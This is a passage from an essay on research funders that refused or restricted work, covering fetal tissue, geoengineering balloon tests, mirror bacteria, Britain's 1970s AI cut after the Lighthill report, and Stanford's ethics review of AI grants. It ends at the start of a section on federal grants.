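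Scientists also dispute whether the alternatives to fetal tissue are good enough. In Johnson's *NIH says it will stop funding research using human fetal tissue*, Tomasz Nowakowski, a neuroscientist at the University of California, San Francisco, said that brain organoids lack certain cells that seem important in the formation of brain tumours. Lawrence Goldstein, an emeritus professor at the University of California, San Diego, argued that scientists need real tissue to check whether a model is accurate. His argument is a strong reply to the claim that models can already replace fetal tissue, because without the tissue researchers may not notice what a model leaves out.

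Some people think the research is wrong even if it works. Tadeusz Pacholczyk of the National Catholic Bioethics Center welcomed the NIH's policy and said that previous administrations had failed to put ethical limits on the research. The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) replied that strict rules already governed consent and prohibited anyone from profiting from donations. It also objected that the NIH had given scientists no warning, even those whose projects had passed peer review.

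The exception for tissue from miscarriages may help very few projects. In *How NIH ending funding for human fetal tissue research could affect studies* (ABC News, 2026), a researcher says that genetic abnormalities, infection or injury often make such tissue unsuitable. Miscarriages are also unpredictable, so scientists cannot easily plan to collect the tissue in good condition.

There is little evidence so far that other funders have taken over paying for the work. In January, Zack expected to separate his fetal tissue research from his NIH projects but saw few good sources of money for it. Steven Finkbeiner, who studies Alzheimer's disease at the Gladstone Institutes in San Francisco, hoped to continue if he could find another funder. Goldstein named CIRM as a possible source but thought nothing could adequately replace the NIH.

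California at least has the means to help. Its voters gave CIRM another $5.5 billion in 2020, and in June 2026 CIRM (2026) approved a record research budget of $662 million for the coming year. That is more than 12 times what the NIH had been spending on projects that used fetal tissue. But the budget covers stem cell and gene therapy research in general, and is not evidence that CIRM has replaced any of the lost grants.

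The earlier restrictions offer some evidence that scientists will look for other funding. Kwon's *Scientists Grapple with US Restrictions on Fetal Tissue Research* reported that some changed their projects and others sought different funding. One university programme that supplied mice containing human fetal tissue gave up the federal money it had relied on for nearly three decades, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Fetal tissue research restrictions disrupting studies into major diseases* (2020). The loss threatened the work of scores of other researchers who needed the mice. Senior scientists also warned younger colleagues to avoid the field, which could reduce research long after the money returned.

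The NIH may restrict funding for embryonic stem cell research next. The day after the fetal tissue decision, it stopped accepting new lines for its registry and asked for public comment on whether other methods could replace the cells. Ropes & Gray's *NIH Prohibits Use of Federal Funds for Research Involving Human Fetal Tissue* (2026), a law firm's analysis, warns that restrictions on embryonic stem cells would affect even more scientists than the fetal tissue decision. While the pause lasts, federally funded researchers can use only the lines already on the registry, much as under Bush.

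## Experiments refused before they began

The stem cell and fetal tissue rules affected laboratories that already had staff, equipment and unfinished projects. Funders can also withhold support before the first experiment. They have done so, or promised to, in two fields where critics feared the technology that an experiment might lead to: deliberately cooling the climate and creating bacteria from mirror-image molecules.

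### The SPICE balloon

Large volcanic eruptions can cool the Earth for a year or two, because the sulphur they send into the stratosphere forms tiny droplets that reflect sunlight. Solar geoengineering would imitate this. A British project, Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE), studied how feasible that might be. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and two other public research councils funded it in 2010, according to REF's *Governing science and technology responsibly*, a case study from Britain's national assessment of university research.

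Most of SPICE was laboratory work and computer modelling, but the team also planned one outdoor test. Engineers would raise a balloon a kilometre above a disused airfield in Norfolk and pump water up a hose attached to it. A real system would need a balloon about 20 kilometres up, and the team wanted to see how a much shorter hose behaved in the wind. The water would have had no effect on the climate.

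EPSRC put a stage gate in front of the test all the same. The team had its grant, but could not fly the balloon until an independent panel had reviewed the plan against five criteria:

- The test was safe, and the team had identified the main risks and could manage them.
- The test complied with the relevant regulations.
- The team would explain the nature and purpose of the project clearly enough to allow a balanced public discussion.
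- The team had described how people might one day use the technology and with what effects, and would revise this account as new information came in.
- The team had a way to find out what the public and interested groups thought of those uses.

The last two criteria concern the technology and have little to do with the test itself, which used a hose full of water. An ordinary safety review would have let the test go ahead. When the panel met in June 2011, it was satisfied on safety and regulation but wanted more work on the other three criteria.

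The team still hoped to fly in October. In late September, EPSRC postponed the test for six months to allow more discussion with the public and outside groups. At about the same time, the ETC Group, which campaigns on new technologies, and dozens of other organisations called for it to be cancelled. They regarded the test, however harmless, as a first step towards deployment.

In May 2012, the project's leader, Matt Watson of the University of Bristol, announced that the team had abandoned the test. He cited the lack of rules for geoengineering experiments and a patent application for a similar delivery system. One of SPICE's engineers had filed the application with a consultant who had advised at the workshop where the project began. The team was trying to persuade the public that it only wanted to learn whether the idea could work, but the application suggested that somebody might profit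 if it did.

The REF case study credits the withdrawal to the framework behind the stage gate, which the social scientists Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten had developed. Universities write these case studies to show the influence of their own research, so they are likely to exaggerate it somewhat. The gate did delay the test, and otherwise the balloon would probably have flown before the patent became a public problem. But EPSRC never refused the test outright. If nobody had applied for a patent, the team might have satisfied the panel and flown the balloon in 2012. The rest of SPICE went ahead, and in October 2013 EPSRC formally adopted the approach it had tried on the project, responsible innovation, as part of its research policy.

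### Harvard's experiment and a new British funder

Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx, relied on private donors, including Bill Gates. Its scientists planned to send instruments up about 20 kilometres by balloon, release up to two kilograms of a chalky powder, and fly back through the plume to see how the particles spread and changed the air. Because there was no research council to impose a stage gate, Harvard appointed an independent advisory committee in 2019.

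The first flight, planned for June 2021 from Kiruna in northern Sweden, would have tested the equipment without releasing any powder. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, and Swedish environmental groups objected that nobody had consulted them. In March 2021, the Swedish Space Corporation, which had agreed to launch the balloon, pulled out. The advisory committee then recommended postponing the flight until the team had consulted people in Sweden. Harvard ended the project in March 2024 without any flights.

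A supplier stopped the Swedish flight, and the university's own committee made it hard to reschedule, though the donors had not withdrawn. Donors who believe in a project may be less inclined than a public agency to obstruct it, but the researchers still needed a launch site and the goodwill of the people living nearby.

Neither cancellation settled whether outdoor tests should happen. In May 2025, thirteen years after SPICE gave up its balloon, the British state was again paying for outdoor tests, this time through the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a newer public funder created to support high-risk research. ARIA announced about £57 million for 21 projects on cooling the climate, five of which included outdoor experiments. In one, a team led from Cambridge would expose small samples of mineral dust to the stratosphere inside a balloon's payload and bring them back down.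 ARIA requires its teams to publish an environmental assessment and consult local people before any outdoor work, much as the SPICE panel had wanted.

### Why scientists warned against mirror bacteria

Many molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from "right-handed" components and its proteins from "left-handed" ones. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite version of every such molecule. Nobody has built one yet, and ordinary bacteria could not evolve into one because they would have to reverse all their molecules at once.

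In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, by Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, explains that living things recognise one another largely by the shape of their molecules. An immune system that evolved to detect ordinary bacteria might barely respond to mirror ones, so an infection could grow unchecked in people, animals or plants. The viruses and many of the predators that keep bacterial populations down might also be unable to attack them. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of all plant and animal species.

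They did not think careful handling would solve the problem. Accidents happen even in high-security laboratories, and somebody could deliberately misuse the organism or repeat the work without the safeguards. Drugs or resistant crops might protect some people and fields, but nobody could distribute them through every forest and ocean.

The benefits looked small by comparison. Mirror versions of single molecules are useful, partly because the body breaks them down slowly, which could help medicines last longer. But chemists can already make such molecules without a mirror bacterium.

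A funder helped start the inquiry into mirror life. Ornes, in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, reports that someone in the biosecurity group at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, suggested the topic. In 2019, the organisation began funding biosecurity research by Kevin Esvelt of the MIT Media Lab, including work on this question. Esvelt grew worried and took his concerns to the Stanford microbiologist David Relman in February 2022, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman was troubled too, and both men later signed the warning.

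Most of the 38 had at first doubted that mirror bacteria could be a major danger, and some had hoped to create them. Their change of mind makes the warning more credible, but it doesn't show that they are right about the immune system, and they acknowledged that their analysis was uncertain.

The scientists recommended that research aimed at creating mirror bacteria not be permitted, and that funders make clear they would not support it. They also wanted to stop anyone from producing a full mirror genome or a complete set of mirror proteins. They proposed no new limits on other research into mirror molecules, and thought most work on building ordinary cells from scratch should continue. A 299-page technical report accompanied the article, and AAI (2025), an association of American immunologists, notes that it also asked scientists to pause research in the area while discussions took place.

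### What funders have promised

Only a few years earlier, public agencies were funding research on mirror cells. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million in 2019 to a group that wanted to design, build and "safely deploy" them. China's National Natural Science Foundation and the European Commission supported work with related aims. Researchers have since scaled back or abandoned these projects.

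The National Science Foundation has since supported work that does not require a living mirror organism. A listing for the project, *Probing the Interactions of Mirror DNA with Cellular Machinery using Cell-Free Systems*, describes a study of how mirror DNA interacts with the machinery of ordinary cells. It cites rising concern about mirror bacteria as background.

Private funders took longer to adopt rules. As of June 2025, no major international funder outside government had restricted mirror biology or required special oversight of it, according to *Will any major international non-governmental research funders implement specific policies* (2025), a question the RAND Forecasting Initiative put to forecasters. The question covered the Wellcome Trust, the Gates Foundation, the Novo Nordisk Foundation, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative and five drug companies.

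The clearest commitment since then came from Renaissance Philanthropy, an American organisation that runs science-funding programmes with donors' money. On 18 November 2025, it published a statement titled "Why We Won't Fund Research Towards the Creation of Mirror Organisms". Ireland cites this statement as evidence that several American funders have taken a position. Some have said that they will not fund research aimed at creating mirror life, and others have said that the synthetic biology they support should avoid enabling it. The second promise is broader because a project can bring mirror life closer without aiming to create it.

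UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which oversees Britain's research councils, has done much less. It added mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused. Applicants must therefore consider the danger, but the guidance does not rule out funding.

Scientific and international bodies have gone further than most funders, although they cannot withhold anyone's grant.

| Body | Date | Position |
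|---|---|---|
| Signatories at a biotechnology conference at Asilomar, California | 2025 | Nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks |
| Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety | 2025 | Supports the key findings of the December 2024 analysis |
| UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee | By February 2026 | Recommends a precautionary global moratorium |
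| UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board | March 2026 | Mirror life could be a catastrophic threat to humanity, and the ability to develop it is growing |

None of these positions is binding. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the British think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told Ireland he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not imposed a moratorium at once. He thought the minimum rule, a ban on research that leads directly to mirror life, was "completely uncontroversial".

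Discussion has moved faster than policy. Several people who wrote the warning convene meetings through the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. The fund sponsored a workshop at the National Academies, which published the proceedings in 2026. Sloan Foundation's *Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund* records a private foundation's grant to the fund for its dialogues. The fund also provides the secretariat for an international group drafting policy recommendations. Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* names the group's four co-chairs, including Maria Leptin, president of the European Research Council, one of the largest public funders of basic science in Europe. She serves in a personal capacity, so her participation does not commit the council. Two other co-chairs, Wilmot James and Chenli Liu, signed the 2024 warning.

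In October 2026, *Advances and risks in mirror life research*, from the European Commission's Ethics Advice Mechanism, argued that it was time to discuss at what point between single mirror molecules and whole organisms policymakers should stop the research.

### The Bio Funders Compact

Funders already have a general agreement they could apply to mirror bacteria. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological dangers, publishes a pledge for organisations that pay for research in the life sciences. Those who sign NTI's *Bio Funders Compact* make five commitments:

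- They review proposals for safety and security before they fund them.
- They check after the award that researchers are following good practice.
- They write a plan for carrying out the pledge that suits their own organisation.
- They appoint a person or team to oversee the reviews.
- They share good practice with other funders.

The compact also suggests that qualified reviewers examine any project that might produce a highly transmissible and virulent agent, including its risks, its laboratory and its researchers' training. They would compare approving the project with rejecting it, and with answering the same question in a safer way. Marc Lipsitch had wanted officials to make a similar comparison for virus experiments. The review would also cover work done only on a computer if somebody could turn the design into a harmful organism.

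After the award, the funder could inspect the laboratory and audit its procedures. The grant agreement could require researchers to report accidents, near misses and any change of plan that creates a new risk. This requirement would be especially useful for mirror biology, where a project might start with harmless molecules and later move towards making a mirror cell. The agreement could also let the funder suspend or end funding after a serious violation.

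Another suggestion is that funders share records of the research they have declined. Otherwise, a scientist turned down by one foundation could apply to another that does not know about the refusal. Sharing is optional, and it would work only among funders who take part.

The compact does not mention mirror life, require anyone to refuse a particular kind of project, or set a penalty for signatories that break their commitments. NTI's *Mirror Life Threats* proposes using the compact, and a related forum for funders, to restrict funding for high-risk mirror biology. The signatories would have to agree on which experiments are too risky, and scientists have not yet agreed on that.

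### The advantages of refusing early

Nobody is known to be trying to create a mirror bacterium, so a funder can refuse such work today without closing a laboratory or wasting a half-finished experiment. The gain-of-function pause, by contrast, interrupted some researchers' experiments. Refusing mirror bacteria work also leaves no animals to look after, whereas the NIH's chimpanzees still needed care after it retired them from research.

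The research has no commercial backing either. *Risks of mirror bacteria*, published by JCVI, the American genetics institute where several of the 38 scientists work, describes interest in mirror bacteria as purely academic. Companies that want mirror proteins can make them chemically, so a ban on mirror bacteria would cost them little. Sebastian Oehm, one of the 38, co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins. He told BBC Science Focus, for its article *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, that mirror molecules are very useful and not very dangerous, while the reverse is true of mirror bacteria. He has a commercial interest in distinguishing the two, but even the sceptics have not named an important use that only the bacteria could serve.

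Large funders have particular influence over the creation of mirror bacteria because of its likely cost. *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) estimates that the work may take more than ten years, but that a concerted effort with $500 million to $1 billion might take less time. The National Science Foundation's 2019 grant would cover less than 1% of even the lower figure. Few organisations could pay for the whole effort, and a university team could not hide a project of that size in its ordinary budget.

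Cuéllar and colleagues contrast this with nuclear weapons, which governments began trying to control only after the United States had used them. By then, several countries were unwilling to give up a weapon that offered a military advantage. The comparison is a good argument for acting before anyone depends on a technology, but it is less reassuring about secret programmes, because a government might want a dangerous organism even with no civilian use for it.

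### Refusing on incomplete evidence

Several scientists whose opinions Cara (2026) collected in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* think the warning rests on too much speculation. Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell University, said that researchers were nowhere near building an entire mirror biochemistry, and that nobody knew whether such an organism could survive outside very controlled conditions. Another did not take the threat seriously at all, because no one had come close to making mirror life. This second argument is weak because, although it shows that there is no emergency, researchers also give up little by refusing the work while success is so distant.

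David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, disputes the biology. He told BBC Science Focus that short mirror-image protein fragments have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He also argues that several common antibiotics should still work because they do not depend on the handedness of their target. He says chemists could make mirror versions of others fairly easily. He thinks drug-resistant germs and viruses that jump from animals to people are probably the greater danger.

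The evidence on antibiotics is mixed. Computer simulations by Fady and a colleague suggest that few existing drugs would work against mirror bacteria. Ireland describes the evidence on immune evasion as less certain, and Fady thinks scientists should check immune evasion next. If Perrin is right about immunity, much of the case for a catastrophe would no longer hold.

Funders can pay for research on the dangers of mirror bacteria without paying anyone to make them. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience offers grants for experiments on how immune systems respond to mirror molecules and which antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria, but grantees may not create the bacteria or anything close to them. Such grants largely answer the complaint that refusing to fund experiments keeps us ignorant, at least while funders refuse only attempts to build a mirror organism. Some uncertainty would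 remain, because tests on separate molecules cannot fully predict how a living cell would behave in a body or a forest.

The main dispute over a wider refusal concerns the mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the structure that assembles proteins in every cell. Some researchers want one because it would make useful mirror proteins easier to manufacture. Others fear that it would remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror cell. Fady would prefer that nobody made one, but could accept it if researchers never put it into an organism or synthetic cell. Oehm argues that the limit should lie well short of the final step, because if it lay at that step, crossing it even slightly would be disastrous. He is probably right, but an earlier limit would also rule out more research with a legitimate purpose. Cuéllar and colleagues add that scientists may want to protect their own work, and so should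 not be the only people who decide.

A pledge also binds only those who make it. Cuéllar and colleagues want as many funders as possible to sign, especially the largest, because researchers could otherwise "simply find a different, willing funder". American stem cell scientists did much the same after 2001. A replacement funder would be harder to find for mirror bacteria, because no patients are hoping for a cure and no state or wealthy donor has offered to pay for the work. But funders have not yet had to turn down a determined applicant. The scientists most likely to apply had already changed their minds, and the pledges may have had little to do with that change.

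High costs may not remain a safeguard. The UN board warned that further progress could make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, so a wider range of people might try. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe, a policy research institute, told Ireland that many experts at first thought scientists could regulate themselves. After working through plausible scenarios, including the spread of the technology and international conflict, many of them concluded that existing controls were not enough.

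Some proposals therefore do not depend on funders. One is to ban mirror cells through the Biological Weapons Convention. Another would set legal limits on the mirror DNA that companies may make and sell, so that customers could buy a few genes' worth but not a whole genome or a large part of one. A scientist with a private fortune could ignore funders' pledges but would still need to obtain the mirror DNA.

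## Britain's cut to AI research after the Lighthill report

Public funders cut back AI research in the 1970s. In Britain, the cut followed a report by James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician, who argued that attempts to build generally intelligent machines were failing. He did not call them dangerous or immoral. Many people in the field blame his report for an "AI winter", a worldwide collapse in funding, but historians have better evidence for the report's effects in Britain than for a worldwide collapse.

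### Why the council wanted a report

The Science Research Council was the main funder of British university science, as the American AI pioneer McCarthy notes in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*. It supported the country's most important AI group, which Donald Michie had started in an Edinburgh flat in 1963. *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh* (Williams, Galanos and Yang, 2024) reports that a large council grant paid for the university's first AI department in 1966. Michie held the grant with Christopher Longuet-Higgins and Richard Gregory. Michie wanted to build intelligent robots, while the other two wanted to use computers to understand the human mind.

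The three soon fell out. Howe (2007), who took over Gregory's group when Gregory left in 1970, recalls serious disagreements about the aims of the research in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*. He says the council learned of the discord and responded by asking Lighthill to review the field.

Money was another reason. The council was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and Edinburgh was pressing for a PDP-10, an American computer that most AI researchers in the United States used. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) also mentions the council's concern about costs.

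The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, wrote to Lighthill in September 1971. Lighthill was an expert on fluid flow and had never worked in AI. He delivered his report the following July and charged £491.40 for 39 days' work.

Historians differ on how independent Lighthill was. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, used Lighthill's own papers and found that the council had steered him early on. Thomas Haigh goes further in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, and says the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. Even if Haigh is right, the report also reflected Lighthill's own views. Agar shows that throughout his career Lighthill believed the best research was closely tied to practical problems, and much of AI was not.

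### Lighthill's case against general-purpose machines

Lighthill (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence*, divided the field into three categories.

| Category | Purpose | Examples | Lighthill's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: advanced automation | Replace people in particular tasks | Reading printed text, assembling products, working out chemical structures | Respectable results, but fewer than promised |
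| B: building robots | Imitate human abilities, and so link A with C | Robots with a camera and a hand, chess programs, programs that stack imaginary blocks | Very disappointing |
| C: computer studies of the nervous system | Explain how brains and minds work | Models of nerve networks, vision and memory | Respectable results, mostly of use to psychology |

Lighthill thought category A could flourish alongside engineering, and category C alongside biology or psychology. AI made sense as a single field only if category B connected them, and he concluded that it did not.

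Lighthill's main technical argument concerned the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program has to search. Many AI programs solved problems by searching through possible sequences of steps. If a program has ten choices at each step, there are a million sequences of six steps. A computer 100 times faster could look only two steps further ahead in the same time. He therefore did not expect faster computers to solve this problem for programs that had to search a large body of knowledge.

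Programmers could shorten the search with heuristics, rules of thumb that direct the program to the most promising options. Lighthill replied that these rules came from people. The best chess programs, for example, judged positions with a formula based on human experience, and still played only as well as a good club player. He thought the programmer supplied the intelligence in such programs, and the computer supplied speed and reliability.

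Robots also had to operate in the real world. They needed a lot of computer time to tell simple objects apart, and engineers struggled to give them the coordination that an octopus can learn. Lighthill also speculated that men built robots to make up for being unable to give birth, which hurt his reputation among those men.

Lighthill made an exception for Terry Winograd of MIT, whose program could discuss a table-top world of coloured blocks in ordinary English. He praised it warmly as a contribution to the study of language. But the program needed a large computer to hold a slow conversation about a few blocks, and he expected the combinatorial explosion to prevent the method from extending to wider subjects.

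Lighthill made no costed recommendations. He predicted that category B would lose prestige and then money, and left the decisions to the council. He also thought it unrealistic to expect general systems that could learn from a large body of knowledge before the end of the twentieth century, and he was right. His suggestion that software might never reproduce the brain's ability to organise itself looks much less plausible today.

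### The replies

The council printed the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) early in 1973, with comments from four other scientists. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, said that B should stand for basic research, which aimed to find the general principles of intelligent behaviour, whether or not a brain or a factory used them. He argued that most of the field's new concepts had come from this research, so cutting it would eventually harm A and C as well. He also said that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years, and that finding good heuristics was part of their job.

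Sutherland defended the subject much more strongly than he defended British researchers. He wrote that much of their basic work was about seven years behind that of the leading American laboratories, and that spending £1 million on it immediately would not be worthwhile. He wanted to send young scientists to the United States, buy a PDP-10 computer and support anyone of real promise for five to seven years.

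Michie rejected this low opinion of British AI. He complained that Lighthill had read the work of the leading Americans but had not asked for their views, and had visited Edinburgh without asking to see its robot. Michie saw robots as equipment for testing theories of intelligence, much as wind tunnels are used to test theories of flight. That answers Lighthill's complaint that robots did nothing useful, but the theory still had to produce results, and Michie admitted that it was still primitive.

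The other two were closer to Lighthill's view. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, basically agreed with him and doubted that AI was well defined enough to have a funding policy. Longuet-Higgins, Michie's former ally, welcomed the criticism of robotics but wanted more support for programs that modelled human thought.

The categories would also have been hard to turn into a funding rule. Michie pointed out that Lighthill had put computer chess in B but parcel-packing robots in A. Sutherland could not tell which researchers belonged in B, and warned that the definition would matter a great deal if the council chose between the categories. Officials later had the same trouble defining dangerous virus research.

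In June 1973, Lighthill debated Michie, Gregory and McCarthy at the Royal Institution in London for BBC television. He argued that the general-purpose robot was a mirage. McCarthy dismissed the report in his written review, saying that anyone who took its three categories seriously would find that "most AI researchers lose intellectual contact with Lighthill immediately". According to Agar, eleven researchers at Stanford, MIT and other American institutions had written to Flowers in support that May.

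### What Edinburgh lost and kept

Howe writes that the Lighthill report caused a massive, decade-long loss of confidence in AI among British academics. Williams and colleagues call the following years lean and write that Edinburgh's AI department had only four academic staff by 1979. Neither Howe nor Williams and colleagues say how much money the council withdrew or how many staff the department would otherwise have had.

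The university made the best-documented decision. After its own review in 1974, it merged most of its AI groups into one department and put Michie's work in a separate unit, which Tate (2022), in *AI & Robotics @ Edinburgh*, dates to 1973–77. Longuet-Higgins moved to Sussex, and two more leading researchers left for Edinburgh's computer science group in 1979. The staff was therefore small because of old quarrels and internal moves as well as the council's loss of interest.

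Even the robot work continued for a while. Edinburgh's Freddy II, which could pick the parts of a wooden toy out of a heap and assemble them, ran from 1973 to 1976. Other researchers worked on automated reasoning and children's learning, and David Warren developed an influential version of the programming language Prolog. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks later helped to create modern AI, finished his doctorate at Edinburgh in 1977. In *Edinburgh AI Dept*, the Edinburgh researcher Bundy (1983) described a "vigorous research programme" and steadily growing teaching. He was advertising his own department, but the courses and programs were real.

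Lighthill claimed credit for the recovery. In a 1982 letter that Agar quotes, he wrote that the reorganisation after his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish" while Michie moved to a marginal role. Lighthill had reason to defend his report, but Howe also describes the old structure as full of tension. The council's intervention seems to have hurt Michie's robotics programme much more than some of the other work.

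### The cut in American defence money

Alan Bundy gives the report a much larger role in a later talk, *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence*. According to the talk's abstract, the report led to a drastic reduction in AI funding across the world (Bundy, 2019). Bundy was a young researcher at Edinburgh at the time, so he is a good witness to the mood there, but he was less well placed to see why American officials changed their spending.

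Haigh thinks it is unclear whether the report caused an international collapse. The main funder of AI in the United States had been the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the Defense Department. It reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, and most of the money went to MIT and Stanford. ARPA chose well-connected groups without formal competition and did not require them to deliver anything specific.

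In 1973, Congress prohibited ARPA from funding research not directly related to military needs. After years of war in Vietnam, legislators worried that the military had too much power over university research. The agency, renamed DARPA, began to ask for a clearer military use and attached more conditions to its funding. Responsibility for basic research shifted towards the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency.

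This change had a separate political cause and would probably have happened without Lighthill's report. American funders were also sceptical about AI before his report. They had largely stopped paying for machine translation after a critical report in 1966, which Lighthill cited.

Haigh also questions whether AI as a whole shrank. The main American society for AI researchers grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to about 3,500 by mid-1978, a period that supposedly included the worst years of the AI winter. That growth is hard to reconcile with a general collapse, although membership measures interest rather than funding, and the famous laboratories could have lost money while the subject spread to other universities.

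### Why the British council had so much power

Haigh gives three reasons why early AI depended heavily on government agencies: a few laboratories did most of the research, they needed large and expensive computers, and they had produced little that a company could sell. All three applied to Britain. The two main groups were at Edinburgh and Sussex, so a council that lost faith in Edinburgh no longer trusted much of the country's AI research.

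Commercial money was scarce. In 1969, Michie and Howe had set up a company to sell POP-2, a programming language from their laboratory, but development cost more than the market would pay. Computer manufacturers put considerable resources into chess programs, but this spending could not replace research grants for robotics. Lighthill thought the manufacturers hoped to sell more machines. Several British researchers had told him that they wanted to keep their work civilian, so they were unlikely to ask the armed forces for help.

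The council's power over computers may have mattered as much as its grants. Around 1960, Michie had no digital computer, so he built his first program for learning noughts and crosses out of matchboxes. By 1973, American researchers were sharing programs written for the PDP-10, and British machines had no equivalent software. Sutherland thought no British group would get far without a PDP-10. A refusal to buy one would therefore have cut researchers off from other people's work as well as from processing power. The disadvantage did not last, since Warren and his colleagues had written a Prolog compiler for the PDP-10 by 1977.

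### The money returns

British policy changed when AI began to look useful. Companies became interested in expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in a narrow subject, and Japan announced an ambitious national project called the Fifth Generation. This foreign competition revived British funding. Howe writes that Warren's Prolog, a product of the department Britain had neglected, strongly influenced the Japanese project.

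In October 1982, the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer and Needham, who had backed Lighthill ten years earlier, recommended significantly upgrading Edinburgh's staff and facilities. The council had held a meeting on "intelligent knowledge-based systems" that September, and the meeting's findings became part of the Alvey Programme, a government scheme for joint computing research by companies and universities.

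The Alvey programme began in 1983, and Edinburgh's AI department grew from four academic staff to 15. Its researchers worked on robots, machine vision and natural language, much of which Lighthill had thought unpromising. The programme also funded a major project in speech recognition, where he had called large past spending "wholly wasted".

### An objection to poor results

Some of Lighthill's correspondents predicted that machine intelligence would exceed human intelligence by 2000. He took this as a sign of their poor judgement and did not discuss what would happen if they were right. Longuet-Higgins came closer to an ethical objection, but only in a single sentence at the end of his comments, which warned that automation developed without regard to human thought might harm society.

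The council therefore had an unusually easy case to act on, because research councils routinely turn down work they consider unproductive and need no special policy to do so. Poor results also discouraged other funders. American stem cell scientists could find donors after 2001 because many people expected the research to succeed, but a company that believed Lighthill had no reason to fund Michie's robots.

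When people object to research as dangerous, success makes their worry more serious but also attracts others who want to pay for the work. Frontier developers in 2026 have customers and investors that Michie lacked, so a funder that considered their work too dangerous could not count on everyone else to withhold money.

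## Conditions on public grants and public computing time for AI

In the 1970s, the Science Research Council could hold back British AI partly because it paid for both the researchers and their computers. Governments still give university AI researchers grants and computing time, but attach few conditions about the dangers of the research. The best-documented such condition comes from Stanford, a private university.

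### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

American universities have ethics committees, called institutional review boards, to protect people who take part in experiments. Under federal rules, these boards should not consider the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", as Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* points out. A team that trains a model may have no human subjects, so the board often has nothing to review.

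Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) covers risks to society instead. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe its first year, when it reviewed proposals to the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). They chose grants as the point of control because researchers are often looking for money, and because a project is easiest to change before it starts. The process works as follows:

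1. Applicants attach a statement to their proposal. It describes the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, gives principles for reducing those risks, and explains how the research design applies them.
2. HAI judges the proposals on merit as usual, and sends the ESR panel only those it wants to fund.
3. At least two professors on the panel read each proposal. They write comments for the researchers and privately score their concern from 1 to 5.
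4. The panel meets to discuss the proposals with the highest scores. It clears some proposals and asks the other applicants to respond to its comments.
5. Those applicants reply in writing or talk to the panel's chairs, sometimes more than once.
6. The panel makes a recommendation, and HAI takes the final decision and releases the money.

One team wanted to build sensors that detect stress at work. It recognised that employers or repressive governments might use the sensors for surveillance, but promised only to take privacy seriously. The panel asked for specific design features. The team's first reply explained how it would protect its own data, but not what might happen once somebody sold the technology. The team finally agreed to explain the privacy features, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project. The panel accepted this, although a published explanation would not stop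 an employer from buying a version without those features.

### What the evaluation found

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, six for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. It sent back all six large proposals and ten of the seed proposals. It refused none of them, though at least one panel member wanted to veto several.

Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 seed grants, and 23 projects responded. All respondents were willing to go through the review again, and 58% felt it had influenced the design of their project. Among those whose proposals the panel had sent back, the figure was 67%. Of the 16 researchers interviewed, four could name a specific change they had made. One team studying well-being in buildings was considering making privacy its main research question.

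These results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence that the review made the research safer. The survey recorded what researchers felt, and nobody checked whether they kept their promises. With so few answers, the 58% has a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%. The evaluators did not measure attitudes before the review, and some researchers had chosen this grant programme because of the review. The people who ran the ESR also designed the study, although they brought in outsiders for the interviews. The survey left out the large grants, where the panel had intervened most.

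In 26 of the 35 seed proposals, panel members raised a risk that the applicants had missed. The most common concerns were harm to particular groups, misuse, and a lack of outside input in the design. Bernstein and colleagues sorted all the concerns into 14 categories, none of which was specifically about a model escaping human control or being able to suffer. That is understandable for small university projects in 2020, but it means we can learn little from the evaluation about how such a panel would handle the objections critics now make to frontier training.

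The researchers mostly accepted that the panel should be able to reject a proposal. Engineers were more hesitant, and one argued that a worrying outcome could be a reason to study something more closely. That argument is fair for research into a danger that already exists, but weaker when the research itself would create the danger, as with mirror bacteria.

Stanford HAI still uses the Ethics and Society Review (ESR). Its *2026 Seed Grants* states that HAI expected to award about 25 grants of up to $75,000 each and required every three-page proposal to devote its last page to the ESR statement.

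### Federal grants

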